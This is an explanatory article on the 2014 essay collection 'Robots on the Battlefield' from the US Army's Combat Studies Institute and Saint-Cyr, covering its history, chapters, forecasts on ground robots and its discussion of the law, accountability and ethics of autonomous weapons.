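# "Robots on the Battlefield" (2014), the Saint-Cyr volume on military robots published by the US Army's Combat Studies Institute

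## What is this book, and how did it come about?

*Robots on the Battlefield: Contemporary Perspectives and Implications for the Future* is an English-language collection of essays about military robots and their effects on war. Its four French editors are Ronan Doaré, Didier Danet, Jean-Paul Hanon and Gérard de Boisboissel. The US Army's Combat Studies Institute (CSI) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, published it in January 2014 jointly with the schools of Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan in Brittany, where the French Army trains its officers. The book has 260 pages, plus 35 pages of front matter. American libraries hold it as a government document that readers can open online.

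The Combat Studies Institute (CSI) is a research and publishing office of the US Army Combined Arms Center, the headquarters that runs much of the Army's schooling. Most CSI books are military history. Kendall Gott (2014) announced the release on the Army's website on 13 January and recommended the collection to commanders, planners and national policy makers. Gott describes the book's subject as the legal, ethical, technical and tactical aspects of robotization, the spread of robots through an army's equipment, units and tactics.

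The French partner was CREC, the research centre of the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan schools. Sudoc, the union catalogue of French university libraries, lists Doaré as a jurist, and the French defence libraries' catalogue places Doaré at CREC. Danet and de Boisboissel worked there too. *Robots Underpinning Future NATO Operations* (Hlaváč and Reinštein, 2018) lists both with a CREC address among the members of a NATO study group. *L'inéluctable robotisation de l'armée française* (SD Québec, 2020), a summary of a newspaper interview, gives de Boisboissel's post as research engineer. Hanon wrote about robots and the international system for a defence magazine in 2010, and later edited the papers of a CREC conference with Danet and de Boisboissel.

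References to the book differ slightly on its subtitle and date. Danet's entry for it in Isidore, a French search engine for the humanities and social sciences, has "Contemporary Issues" in the subtitle, while library catalogues in both countries, which are more reliable for titles, have "Contemporary Perspectives". *French and US Army's Dilemma Between Athena and Ares* (Krier, 2014), a master's thesis that a French lieutenant colonel wrote at Fort Leavenworth, dates the book to 2013. But an American catalogue record gives "January 2014" in a publication note, and Gott's announcement is from the same month.

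### Teleoperated and autonomous machines

A military robot can be unmanned without being autonomous. The simplest ones are teleoperated, meaning that a person controls them from a distance. In bomb disposal, for example, a small tracked vehicle approaches a suspect package while its operator stays behind cover, steering it by watching pictures from its cameras on a screen. The vehicle makes no decisions, and if the link fails, the operator can no longer see through its cameras or steer it. A large armed drone such as the American Reaper is more elaborate. Its autopilot can hold a course, but a crew on the ground directs the flight and decides when to fire.

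In an autonomous machine, software interprets sensor readings and selects an action, which the machine carries out without waiting for an operator. Autonomy comes in degrees and applies to particular tasks more than to whole machines. For example, an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), a land vehicle with no one aboard, may follow a road by itself but still need a person to aim and fire its gun.

Specialists often describe these arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting, and Hlaváč and Reinštein include the three usual terms. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the action as it happens.

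The distinction matters most when the action is an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook on the law of war reproduces a definition of lethal autonomous robotics as weapon systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further human intervention". This can include a supervised weapon, if it would fire when the supervisor did nothing, but not a teleoperated one, however far away the operator is.

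Krier found no single standard definition of a military robot and borrowed the one on page xvii of the book's front matter. It describes a system that can perceive, communicate, make decisions, act, and improve its own performance through automatic learning. The system works either under the supervision of human combatants or autonomously "according to preset behavioral rules". Read strictly, this definition excludes the bomb-disposal vehicle, which neither decides nor learns. The requirement to learn is also in tension with the preset rules, since a machine that changes its behaviour with experience may behave in ways that its programmers did not specify.

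In practice the editors used the word more loosely. Krier, citing the same page, reports that Danet and Hanon regarded the ground robot of the day as an appendage of the soldier's eye and arm, incapable of autonomous decisions. They still called it a robot. Hlaváč and Reinštein are also inconsistent, since they define a robot as an autonomous device but write in the same summary of robots that a human drives remotely. A wide definition fits actual usage better, in which a military robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them for an armed force, whether a person steers it or it partly directs itself.

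Danet and Hanon's introduction pairs robotization with digitization, the linking of soldiers, vehicles and headquarters through computers and data networks. An army can digitize without robots, for instance by giving each platoon a screen showing where the other platoons are. Robotizing without digitizing is harder, because a teleoperated machine depends on a data link to its operator. In their title, Danet and Hanon ask whether the two developments amount to "Evolution or Robolution?", a blend of "robot" and "revolution".

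### From Paris and Coëtquidan to Fort Leavenworth

Most of the book's known history took place in France, where military robots were already much discussed by 2010. That year the magazine *Défense et sécurité internationale* published a 98-page special issue on them, *Robotique militaire*, and declared in its subtitle that the revolution was under way. The issue included Hanon's article on the international system and one by Christian Malis, a historian of strategy, on whether robots would bring a new revolution in military affairs, meaning a change in technology, organization and doctrine large enough to alter how armies fight wars. Antonin Tisseron (2012) wrote in *Robotique et guerres futures* that the interest arose because mine-clearing robots, drones and teleoperated weapons had multiplied over the previous decade, with the United States and Israel in the lead.

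CREC began with ethics and law, holding two study days on the robotization of the battlefield at the École militaire in Paris on 18 June and 14 December 2010. Doaré and the philosopher Henri Hude edited the proceedings as *Les Robots au cœur du champ de bataille* ("Robots at the Heart of the Battlefield"), a 214-page book published by Economica in Paris in 2011.

The papers from a conference at Coëtquidan in November 2011 became a thicker book on a wider subject, *La guerre robotisée* (2012), "Robotized War", which Danet, Hanon and de Boisboissel edited for the same Economica series. CREC's division for "global action and land forces" organized the conference, which ran from 9 to 11 November according to the proceedings, though one catalogue note gives only the 9th and 10th. According to the library abstract, robots were already a reality on the battlefield but had not yet been properly integrated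 into command and strategy. The contributors described the innovations they expected and considered the strategic and philosophical upheaval these might cause among military personnel.

The English book has the same editors as these two French volumes, except for Hude. It also drew on *The Use of Robots on the Battlefield*, a Czech collection edited by Václav Křivánek and Alexandr Štefek about the benefits, constraints and limitations of robots for soldiers. According to a note in the French defence libraries' record, the 2014 book includes chapters from *La guerre robotisée* and the Czech collection. The note does not list which chapters came from which volume.

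*Les Robots au cœur du champ de bataille* is absent from that note, but it was probably a source as well. Éric Germain's chapter in the English book has nearly the same title as his talk at the December 2010 study day on law. He most likely translated or reworked the talk for the chapter, though the similar titles don't prove this.

Similar titles connect two more chapters with earlier French publications. Tisseron's chapter, "Robotic and Future Wars: When Land Forces Face Technological Developments", has almost the same title as Tisseron's 2012 French study. Malis called the 2010 magazine article "Extrapolations" and the chapter "New Extrapolations", which suggests a revision or a sequel.

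Some contributors knew less when they made their forecasts than a reader would assume from the book's publication date, January 2014. The papers from the Coëtquidan conference were more than two years old when CSI published them, and those from the Paris study days were older still. Unless the contributors revised their texts, they wrote them before 2013, when Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots.

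### The contents

Krier's bibliography identifies the introduction and five chapters:

| Contributor | Title | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Didier Danet and Jean-Paul Hanon | "Digitization and Robotization of the Battlefield: Evolution or Robolution?" | Introduction (front matter) |
| Antonin Tisseron | "Robotic and Future Wars: When Land Forces Face Technological Developments" | 3–18 |
| Mark Hagerott | "Robots, Cyber, History and War" | 19–32 |
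| Christian Malis | "New Extrapolations: Robotics and Revolution in Military Affairs" | 33–48 |
| Éric Germain | "Stakeholders and Issues", with a subtitle about how international law on military robotics might change | 67–72 |
| Benoît Royal | "Ethical Problems for European Industrial, Political and Military Leaders" | 119–128 |

These contributors came from both research and the armed forces. Tisseron was an associate researcher at CREC. Hagerott, the only American, was a retired US Navy captain and a professor at the US Naval Academy, whom Krier describes as a specialist in the "Cyber-Robotic Revolution". Royal was a French general who had published a book on the ethics of the French soldier in 2008. Krier found most of the collection's conclusions useful because its articles take an army's point of view. Much of the public debate about military robots at the time concerned drones, which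 in the United States were largely the air force's responsibility.

The five chapters fill 62 of the 260 pages. The abstract in the defence libraries' catalogue gives a rough idea of the rest. It lists the robotization and digitization of the battlefield, robotics in future wars, the organization of army units, the legal aspects of military robots, robots and civil liberties, and ethics, and it ends in an ellipsis. The chapters in Krier's bibliography follow the same order, with future wars first, law at page 67 and ethics at page 119. If the abstract follows the table of contents, unit organization is covered between pages 49 and 66, and civil liberties somewhere between pages 73 and 118.

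Pages 129 to 260, half the book, are the last and longest stretch without a confirmed author. They may include more chapters on ethics or the chapters from Křivánek and Štefek's collection. They may also include the technical and tactical articles that Gott's announcement mentions, since none of the five known titles is plainly technical.

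## How did its authors expect robots to change land warfare?

The introduction and the first three chapters treat robots as a change in the way armies fight. Danet and Hanon ask whether robots bring evolution or "robolution", and the passages that Krier cites from their introduction lean towards evolution. They observed that Western forces had deployed more and more robots in Afghanistan, but that the soldier's role and the basic characteristics of war had stayed the same. They also found armed forces outside the United States rather reluctant to start large robotization programmes.

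According to Krier, "Robots on the Battlefield" predicts in its introduction that growing production would soon put robots like the West's within reach of its adversaries, so the technology would not remain a Western advantage. These adversaries would look for cheap equipment with large effects, as insurgents had done with improvised bombs.

### Why armies wanted robots

The 2012 French study is a good guide to Tisseron's chapter. Krier says that Tisseron concludes the chapter by citing the American political scientist Stephen Rosen, who advised armies to favour versatile and adaptable equipment. The study ends with the same advice. But the chapter is 16 pages long, so it may lack some of the study's examples.

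Tisseron began with how quickly robots had spread. When the US Army's V Corps entered Iraq in 2003, it had one drone and no ground robots. Five years later, American forces there had 12,000 ground robots, mostly small tracked models for reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

The main military reason for using robots was to save lives. Rick Lynch, an American general, told defence companies in 2009 that robots could have saved 122 of the 155 soldiers from Lynch's unit who died in Iraq. Robots would also help shrinking armies watch larger areas and act faster. They don't get hungry or frightened, and they can clear mines all day or work in radioactive areas. Promoters of SWORDS, a small robot with a machine gun, boasted that it could hit a coin at 300 metres, where a trained infantryman needs a target the size of a basketball.

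Tisseron's financial argument is weaker. An American soldier in Afghanistan cost about $1 million a year, as much as six PackBots (a common bomb-disposal robot) or 200 of the simpler MARCbots. But the comparison holds only if a robot replaces a soldier, and a remote-controlled robot still needs someone to steer it. Tisseron also noted that some soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan had risked their lives to recover robots. Commanders had told them the machines were valuable, and some soldiers had become attached to them.

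American plans had already shrunk by the time Tisseron wrote. In 2000 Congress set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, the Army's main programme for new vehicles and robots, in 2009, and then dropped a robotic load carrier and a mine-clearing vehicle. By January 2011 the successor programme retained only communications equipment and small unarmed robots for searching buildings, caves and tunnels. Tisseron attributed the cuts to tight budgets, doubts about the technology and the Army's preference for equipment useful in the wars it was already fighting.

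Another obstacle was that officers often did not know what to ask for. A professor at the US Naval Academy told a Saint-Cyr student that designing a robot required a precise mission, but the naval officer across the desk could not name one. Tisseron found that ideas about using ground robots remained vague, apart from bomb disposal and the reconnaissance of confined spaces. He considered this normal for large institutions, which tend to improve what they already have.

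### What a robot could do for a platoon

Tisseron's most detailed example is the ambush of French paratroopers in Afghanistan's Uzbeen valley on 18 August 2008. Building on an article by Colonel Michel Goya, Tisseron suggested that a robot could have gone ahead of the platoon to look over the pass. Once the shooting began, others could have strengthened the platoon's defences, brought ammunition or fired from farther back without having to take cover.

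But a ground robot might not have been the best scout. A drone has a better view of a pass and its approaches, and if someone outside the platoon flies it, the soldiers don't have to carry it. A ground robot, however, can use the terrain to approach under cover and examine a suspicious object closely, and it can enter rooms and caves, where only the smallest drones can fly.

The paratroopers in the ambush also had neither the time nor a spare soldier to steer a robot under fire. Tisseron therefore called autonomy essential, because shrinking armies would gain little tactical benefit from robots unless one person could direct several. A soldier would give the robot a mission, turn to other work and take back control when it sent an alert, for instance to identify a possible target and authorize fire. To the platoon leader, such a robot would be comparable to a soldier or a three-person team.

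Some weapons already went further. The SGR-A1, a sentry gun South Korea had placed on its northern border, could select targets and open fire by itself. The US Navy thought that requiring human permission to fire limited the performance of Phalanx, its automatic air-defence gun. Both weapons do a much narrower job than a robot moving with infantry.

Tisseron expected enemies to adapt quickly. Bomb makers in Afghanistan were already hiding explosives in rubbish bins and camouflaged holes, where disposal robots could not reach them. In 2009 Iraqi insurgents used a $26 program to intercept video from an American Predator drone. French Harfang drones in Afghanistan depended on a rented civilian satellite that also served media companies. Greater autonomy would reduce robots' dependence on communication links but not end it, since autonomous robots still need to communicate with each other and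 receive new orders.

### Evolution or revolution?

Tisseron recognized that robots had changed the work of drone pilots and generals, but saw precedents for both changes. A drone pilot in the United States could fire missiles during the day and go home to dinner, though weapons had been increasing the distance between enemies since the sling. Generals could watch the same video as junior officers and interfere in their decisions, as commanders had done before robots existed. The American writer Peter W. Singer coined the term "tactical general" for those who did this.

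In Tisseron's view, war would remain a clash of wills between groups. It might involve less bloodshed but cost as much money or more, so a country's wealth and technology would count for more than its population. De Roucy Rochegonde (2026) traces this kind of distinction to the Prussian theorist Clausewitz, who held that technology changes war's character but not its nature. De Roucy Rochegonde also recalls an objection from 1970 by the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who argued that power rests on people's cooperation, so even a tyrant needs soldiers who obey. An army of robots with no people involved could remove that need. Neither the machines in Tisseron's study nor today's ground robots come close to this, since they still need many people to operate them.

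Tisseron concluded that robotization had barely begun. The study ends with three stages that Camille Rougeron, a French writer on air power, described in 1939. A new weapon at first modestly supports existing ones, then takes a direct part in combat, and finally acquires missions of its own. Tisseron did not say when robots would reach the second or third stage, so the forecast is hard to test beyond its general claim that robots would very probably become more important.

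Hagerott took a longer view. Krier summarizes the chapter's central scheme, which divides warfare into three "realms" according to how far machines have entered it:

- In the social-human realm, social factors and values come first, and robots only help soldiers with their tasks.
- In the integrated realm, operators and machines divide the parts of a mission between them.
- In the machine realm, people are absent or have very limited access, as in cyberspace.

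*Can Humans Flourish in the Age of Robots, Cyberspace, and Artificial Intelligence* (Hagerott, 2019), a later set of lecture slides, illustrates the scheme with historical examples. Hagerott places the Battle of Lepanto in 1571, where infantry fought across the decks of galleys, in the social-human realm. Against the Spanish Armada in 1588, by Hagerott's account, the English took no infantry to sea and relied on their ships' guns. Hagerott places this battle in the integrated realm because sailors and machines fought as one system. The social-human realm did not disappear, because each new realm in the scheme adds to those before it.

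Hagerott's scheme allows for a deeper break than Tisseron's. The timeline in the slides places an armed autonomous vehicle at 2014, with a question mark, near the start of the machine realm. The slides also include a theory of "lock-in", which holds that a new technology is easy for a society to redirect at first, but becomes harder to redirect as money, jobs and political interests build up around it. If the theory is right, early decisions about military robots would matter even while the machines were few and clumsy. However, the slides were made five years after the book, and the chapter may not contain the timeline's examples or the theory.

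Malis looked for the forces behind the change and put them into an equation, which Krier quotes from page 36:

Automation = Digitization × Protection × Downsizing of Armed Forces

None of these terms has a unit, so the equation is only shorthand for a relationship. Digitization supplies the data and links that robots need, while the wish to protect soldiers and the shortage of them are reasons to use robots. Because Malis multiplied the terms, a low value for any of them limits automation. Read literally, the equation implies that an army with excellent networks and a strong wish to avoid casualties would still automate little if it had plenty of soldiers.

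Krier adds a forecast but does not make clear how much of it comes from Malis. Expensive technology would make armies smaller, robots would do more of the close fighting, and conventional troops would occupy and organize the disputed territory. The tactical gains could be worthless if the local population regarded the robots as illegitimate. Krier does not report whether Malis thought this amounted to a revolution in military affairs.

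These authors differ most over who does the close fighting. Danet and Hanon kept the soldier at the centre and saw the robot as an extension of the soldier's eye and arm. Tisseron wanted the soldier to supervise several robots but still expected people to bear the burdens of war. In the forecast Krier attaches to Malis's equation, robots take over much of the fighting and soldiers hold the ground afterwards.

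### How units might use robots

Krier cites no chapter on how army units would be organized, but Tisseron's study partly addresses the subject. Drawing on Singer, it describes two ways of grouping robots. In the first, either a "mother robot" or a crewed vehicle carries smaller machines into action and releases them. This arrangement suits large robots and heavy weapons. The second is a swarm of many machines that each choose their own movements but act together. Swarms suit surveillance and attack because they can overwhelm defences and losing a few cheap machines matters little.

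An annex to the study, based on a CREC study day in January 2011, goes through an army's functions one by one. It includes robotic messengers, disposable ground robots that guide artillery fire, and robotic armoured vehicles that move ahead of the main force. Robotic supply convoys would save many drivers, but if only the leading trucks were robots, the enemy could let them pass and shoot at the crewed trucks behind. Alternatively, robotic trucks could follow a crewed one at a safe distance, like trailers without a tow bar. The annex also describes "suicide" drones for strikes deep behind enemy lines as undeniably useful, though legally and ethically difficult.

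General Michel Yakovleff developed a similar idea in three articles in *Eurosatory 2012* (Yakovleff, Ribnikar and colleagues, 2012), a collection from the French defence journal *Revue Défense Nationale*. The articles share the book's English title but are separate from it. Yakovleff imagined a swarm of robots surrounding an infantry platoon in a city. Most would be about the size of a cat, and each would have a single sensor. They would watch the platoon's flanks and rear, as well as upper floors and basements, and contact the soldiers only when they detected something.

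Yakovleff estimated that, with robots, a platoon of about 30 could achieve the same effect with 10 to 15 fewer people. But he preferred to keep the platoon at full strength, because after an alert each robot would need a soldier to control it and interpret its data. He demanded more autonomy than Danet and Hanon saw in the machines of their day, and did not count teleoperated vehicles as robots. He gave armed robots a marginal role and would forbid them to fire without a human order.

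### Ground robots in recent wars

By 2026 armies had used UGVs in several wars, mostly for the supporting jobs that Tisseron and the CREC annex listed. In *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations*, Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček (2026) compared the use of UGVs in Syria, Gaza and Ukraine, reviewed experiments and simulations, and consulted ten military practitioners. They concluded that UGVs were best suited to carrying supplies, evacuating the wounded, reconnaissance and engineering work such as mine clearance. They considered direct combat promising but much harder.

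The strength of the evidence for this conclusion varies among the three wars. Syria mainly illustrates the difference between dangerous but well-defined work, such as clearing mines, and combat, in which a robot has to keep up with fast decisions in difficult terrain. The public evidence is thinnest for Gaza, where Böhm and colleagues could not establish how many UGVs Israel used or with what effect. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025), Yaron Sarig, who heads its office for AI and autonomy, said that Israel had deployed tens of thousands of autonomous systems, including ground robots. But Sarig's office develops such systems, and his figure combines ground robots with drones, so it does not establish how many ground robots Israel used or how effective they were.

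Ukraine provides the most evidence, and development is fastest there. Ground robots, some of them armed, work alongside drones, electronic warfare and improvised weapons. Many are still teleoperated and depend on good communications, and Tisseron's worries about this dependence have held up well. Böhm and colleagues describe tests of an experimental vehicle in which jamming could completely cut the link to the control station, and hills and other obstacles weakened the signal.

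Some simulations support the idea of robots as cheap, expendable members of a group. In one virtual experiment, small UGVs carrying sensors, anti-tank weapons and mines could disrupt or slow a mechanized attack. Other simulations suggested that enemy fire would destroy many evacuation vehicles near the front, so armies should buy simple ones they can afford to lose. But Böhm and colleagues warn against treating these results as proof that UGVs can replace combat units.

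Most ground robots thus remain in Rougeron's first stage, as helpers, although some have begun to take part in combat. Robots do much of the carrying and clearing while soldiers still do most of the close fighting on the ground, which is almost the reverse of the forecast that Krier attached to Malis's equation. The forces in the equation look sounder than the forecast, since the tasks that UGVs perform best are mainly meant to protect soldiers, and Böhm and colleagues connect the development of UGVs with digitization. In Hagerott's scheme, such teleoperated machines belong to the first two realms.

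The French Army has become less hesitant to use robots since Danet and Hanon described forces outside the United States as reluctant. It has explored ground robots since 2021, when the armed forces set a target of combat-ready robots by 2040. AFP's *French army hopes for combat-ready robots by 2040* (2025) reports on a trial west of Paris in which robots with wheels, tracks or legs crossed obstacles and avoided traps. General Bruno Baratz, the army's commander for future combat, hoped to have the first ground robots ready for its units within three years. They would start with logistics, in robotic convoys or as "mules" carrying equipment.

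Ground robots have progressed more slowly than drones. Cheap, abundant drones were already changing the war in Ukraine, much as Danet and Hanon had expected low-cost technology to do. The ground robots in the French trial also needed drones to guide them effectively. Thales brought a ground robot with a launch pad for a drone, which looked for obstacles and mapped a route. This supports Tisseron's view that a drone is often the better scout, and suggests that drones and ground robots work best together.

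General Tony Maffeis, head of the army's technical branch, told AFP in 2025 that robots were already very useful for protecting units. Maffeis added that the army still had to prove they could make its forces more effective in contact with an enemy.

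## What did it say about law, responsibility and ethics?

"Robots on the Battlefield" discusses which laws apply to robots that an army sends into contact with an enemy, and who is responsible if they injure the wrong person. It covers these questions in its legal and ethical chapters, including Éric Germain's on international law and General Benoît Royal's on ethics. Part of the book probably grew out of the CREC study day of 14 December 2010, where speakers discussed both questions.

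### The questions in 2010

Speakers from companies including the aerospace group EADS filled much of the morning, according to the day's programme, Écoles de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan's *Robots militaires terrestres* (2010). One talk covered the legal problems manufacturers face when drones and ground robots work together in one weapon system. For example, if a drone sends a ground robot the wrong position and the robot fires, the fault could lie in either machine or in the link between them, and a different company may have built each part.

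Another talk was about technical standards, which already affected the law of civilian robotics and might do the same for military robots. A third dealt with drones under 25 kilograms that an infantryman can carry, and whether the legal thinking about them could extend to ground robots. A fourth extrapolated from real disasters to the legal problems of serious accidents involving robots.

The afternoon talks were about the armed forces' own responsibilities. They covered liability for using ground robots, the robots' effect on international humanitarian law, how they compare with drones in international law, and civil liberties in peacekeeping. Germain spoke near the end about how the international legal framework might change.

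Industry's interest in the law was partly commercial, since an army might not buy a machine it cannot use without legal risk. EGE's *Cadre juridique ethique et normatif*, a more recent report from a French school of economic warfare, similarly argues that a robotic system has military value only if France can use it without risking prosecution at the International Criminal Court or a political crisis at home.

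### Does existing law cover military robots?

International humanitarian law applies to robots even though no treaty deals specifically with them, because its main rules cover whatever weapons an army uses. The principle of distinction requires armed forces to tell civilians from combatants and attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Other rules prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

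These rules apply to a teleoperated robot much as they do to a rifle, because a person sees the target and decides whether to fire. With an autonomous weapon system, people decide earlier, when they program the machine and send it out, and they know less about the situation in which it will fire.

Writers disagree about whether this leaves a legal vacuum. Krier thought it did, at least on who is responsible for a robot's actions. Bianchi and Hayim, two international lawyers, warned of a "hiatus" between the laws of war and the reality of conflict unless the law evolved quickly. Jeangène Vilmer (2012), in *Robots létaux autonomes*, found no legislation specific to military robots but a "patchwork" of rules that more or less applied to them. Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon*, holds that existing law limits the development and use of autonomous weapons.

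Armies must follow the general rules of war even without a special treaty on robots, so "legal vacuum" is too strong a term. Those rules are fairly clear for teleoperated robots but hard to apply to machines that choose their own targets.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that are developing or acquiring a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit it. Jeangène Vilmer noted that this safeguard does not cover surveillance systems, although armies can easily arm them later, as the United States did with the Predator drone after September 2001. He also noted that it is unclear whether Article 36 binds countries outside the protocol, such as the United States, Israel and India. The United States has its own policy of reviewing new weapons, but he saw no sign that it would give up a useful weapon of doubtful legality.

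### Who is responsible when a robot injures someone?

In an example that is not from the book, an army at war puts an armed robot at the gate of a supply depot. At dusk a plumber walks towards the gate with a length of pipe on his shoulder, and the robot shoots him in the leg.

If the robot was teleoperated, an operator who could see that the man was a harmless civilian and fired anyway committed a war crime, just as a soldier with a rifle would have. If the operator reasonably mistook the pipe for a rocket launcher, there was probably no crime.

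Now suppose that the robot's software selected the target and fired. Nobody decided to shoot this particular man, and punishing the robot would be pointless. Responsibility could still fall on several parties:

- **The commander.** Commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not try to prevent or punish them. Jeangène Vilmer thought this doctrine fitted robots badly, because a commander can neither stop a fully autonomous robot at the last moment nor punish it afterwards. But a commander who knew that the robot confused pipes with weapons, and still put it at a gate that civilians used, could be responsible for that decision.
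- **The manufacturer or programmer.** Jeangène Vilmer considered it fair to blame them only for negligence, and thought the intent needed for a criminal conviction would be hard to prove. Naessens (2025) notes that even the heads of arms companies can be criminally liable if they knowingly take part in violations. A company that hid failed tests would therefore be in more danger than one that made an honest mistake.
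- **The state.** Naessens gives the state, or another party to the conflict, the primary responsibility under international humanitarian law. If the shooting broke the law, the state could owe compensation even if no court convicted anyone.

Human supervision would not necessarily be enough. Some defensive weapons react too quickly for a person to intervene, and people may trust a machine too much even when they have time. Krier gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, despite evidence that it was something else.

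Berrendorf and Bontridder argue that autonomy in weapons erodes existing forms of responsibility, and GIGA, a German research institute, describes a widening "accountability gap". In the depot example, the gap is mainly in criminal law, where a serious error may occur without anyone being guilty of a crime. This can also happen when an ordinary missile malfunctions, but autonomous weapons could make such cases much more common.

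### Peacekeeping and civil liberties

The 2010 talk on civil liberties was about how much room there was between total security control and individual freedom in a peacekeeping operation. According to the French defence libraries' catalogue, the book also covers civil liberties, but that is not enough to show that the talk became a chapter.

Peacekeepers work among people they are supposed to protect, often where there is no armed conflict. In those places, human rights law limits force more strictly than the law of war does. A sentry robot programmed for a battlefield could break these limits even if it worked perfectly, for instance by shooting at an armed man whom a police officer would first try to arrest.

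Unarmed robots raise questions too. Jeangène Vilmer listed sensors that work at night or through walls, recognition software, and access to databases. A patrol robot with this equipment could help protect a town, but it could also record who attended a political meeting. The army would have to decide how long to keep the recordings and whether to share them with the local police. The robot's cameras might also make soldiers behave better by recording any abuses they commit.

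Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, saw a wider risk. He observes in the ICRC casebook that the use of armed drones had easily spread beyond recognized battlefields. States had used them against suspected terrorists in countries where there might be no armed conflict.

### Royal on ethics

Krier's summary of Royal's chapter describes three pressures on industrial, political and military leaders. The first is society's fascination with robots, which speeds up research, especially when robots are expected to save lives. Second, robots designed to wound or kill raise questions about international law and fundamental liberties that designers and political authorities will find increasingly hard to avoid. Third, people in Western societies no longer accept misfortune as inevitable and instead look for someone to blame, so politicians will sooner or later have to consider laws on robots.

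A French case that Krier describes elsewhere in the thesis illustrates this last pressure. After the Uzbeen ambush of 2008, the families of seven dead soldiers filed a complaint accusing the chain of command of negligence. Once an army owns robot scouts like the one Tisseron imagined at Uzbeen, bereaved families could also ask why the commander did not send one.

Royal also contrasted France with the United States, arguing that French ethical thinking about armed drones and robots was primarily philosophical and that the Defence Ministry's first official document on them had linked strategy with ethics. In the United States, the State Department's legal adviser had borrowed Hillary Clinton's phrase "smart power" to justify drones, which Royal took as a sign that communication mattered more than ethical rules.

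This seems unfair to the Americans, who had required legal reviews of new weapons since at least 2003. France could also more easily take its time reflecting, since it had not yet armed its drones.

In written answers to Krier in 2014, separate from the chapter, Royal was more specific. Royal did not oppose armed drones or combat robots as such, and wrote that France could use them like aircraft or artillery, under rules of engagement, in an official operation that the UN had legitimized. Royal called the American strategy of targeted killing the "grave problem".

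Krier also asked whether screens and sensors change how soldiers regard their enemies. Royal thought they did. Drone pilots who go home every night may lose their sense of what their acts of war mean, because perceptions affect people more than facts do. Royal wanted operators to be immersed in the reality of war, and feared that otherwise nothing would restrain the use of ever more destructive weapons from a distance. But Royal conceded that precise cameras can restore some of that reality for the person who fires.

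The evidence in Krier's thesis is mixed. Dave Grossman, a retired American officer who studied killing in war, found no one who had refused to kill from very long range, and no psychiatric trauma from doing so. But his findings date from 1995, before armed drones, and concern people such as bomber crews and artillerymen, who rarely saw their victims. Drone pilots do see their victims, and Krier cites reports of combat stress among these pilots. Physical distance may therefore matter less than what the operator can see.

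### Existing law, new rules or a ban?

By the end of 2012 the public debate had two main camps, which Jeangène Vilmer describes in detail. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, wanted to build machines that would obey the laws of war. A robot has no need to protect itself and does not take revenge, whereas US Marines took revenge when they killed 24 civilians at Haditha in Iraq in 2005. The US Army funded Arkin's work for three years from 2006, after which he said that such robots could be ready in 10 or 20 years with enough money.

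Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban argued that nobody could turn the law of war into computer code. For example, a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack, but the Red Cross needed about a hundred pages to explain what "direct part" means. They also rejected the claim that robots' lack of emotion was an advantage, arguing that people whose brain injuries prevent them from feeling emotions make poor moral judgements.

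The argument about code is somewhat weaker now. Naessens describes autonomous weapons that use machine learning, so their makers do not have to write every legal distinction as a rule. However, learning also makes a machine's behaviour harder to predict, which was another objection raised in 2012.

Opponents of a ban also doubted that it would work. Campaigners pointed to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but the United States, China and Russia never joined it. *Terminator Ethics* also objects to the campaign's term "killer robots", which can include mines, missiles and remotely piloted drones. Campaigners can answer that a treaty could define the weapons more narrowly.

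Jeangène Vilmer examined several compromises. One would confine a robot's attacks to a "kill box", a set area around a target, but refugees might enter the area after the robot had set out. Another would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, which is difficult in guerrilla wars. An emergency cut-off seemed more realistic because it also serves the army that owns the robot, but someone would have to notice a problem first, perhaps after the robot had done harm.

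Governments remain divided along similar lines. According to TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, the United States and Russia consider existing law sufficient, while Serbia and Kiribati want a total ban. France is in between. EGE reports that France rejects weapons that attack without sufficient human intervention but allows partly autonomous ones under effective human control. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) proposed a similar compromise. It considers weapons without meaningful human control already illegal and wants new rules for partly autonomous ones.

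This compromise is the most convincing of these positions because general law still applies, while new rules could set how much control a person must have. But it depends on agreement about what "meaningful" control is. A supervisor with two seconds to stop an attack has some control, but perhaps not enough to prevent a mistake.

### Germain's outlook and the Geneva decision

Germain, who worked on policy at the French Defence Ministry, wrote about the parties to this debate and the prospects for changing international law. Krier cites the chapter for the observation that Christian churches were already heavily involved in the debate on military robots through their foundations and non-governmental organizations. Krier adds that enemies could exploit the religious side of the issue, because many of the people American and Israeli drones targeted were Muslims.

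Germain was right to look beyond governments and armies. EGE describes civil society, particularly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as increasingly influential. But only governments could change the law, and they moved slowly. Their talks in Geneva began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, critics objected that the talks neglected ethics and security and worked by consensus, which makes it easy for a few states to delay the rest.

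In November 2023 governments asked the expert group that conducts these talks to work out elements of an agreement, without deciding in advance what form it would take. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. This was nearly 16 years after Germain's talk in Paris. Experts have two years to draw up a text, but the conference left open whether it would be legally binding. The article reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and that Russia also resisted binding rules.

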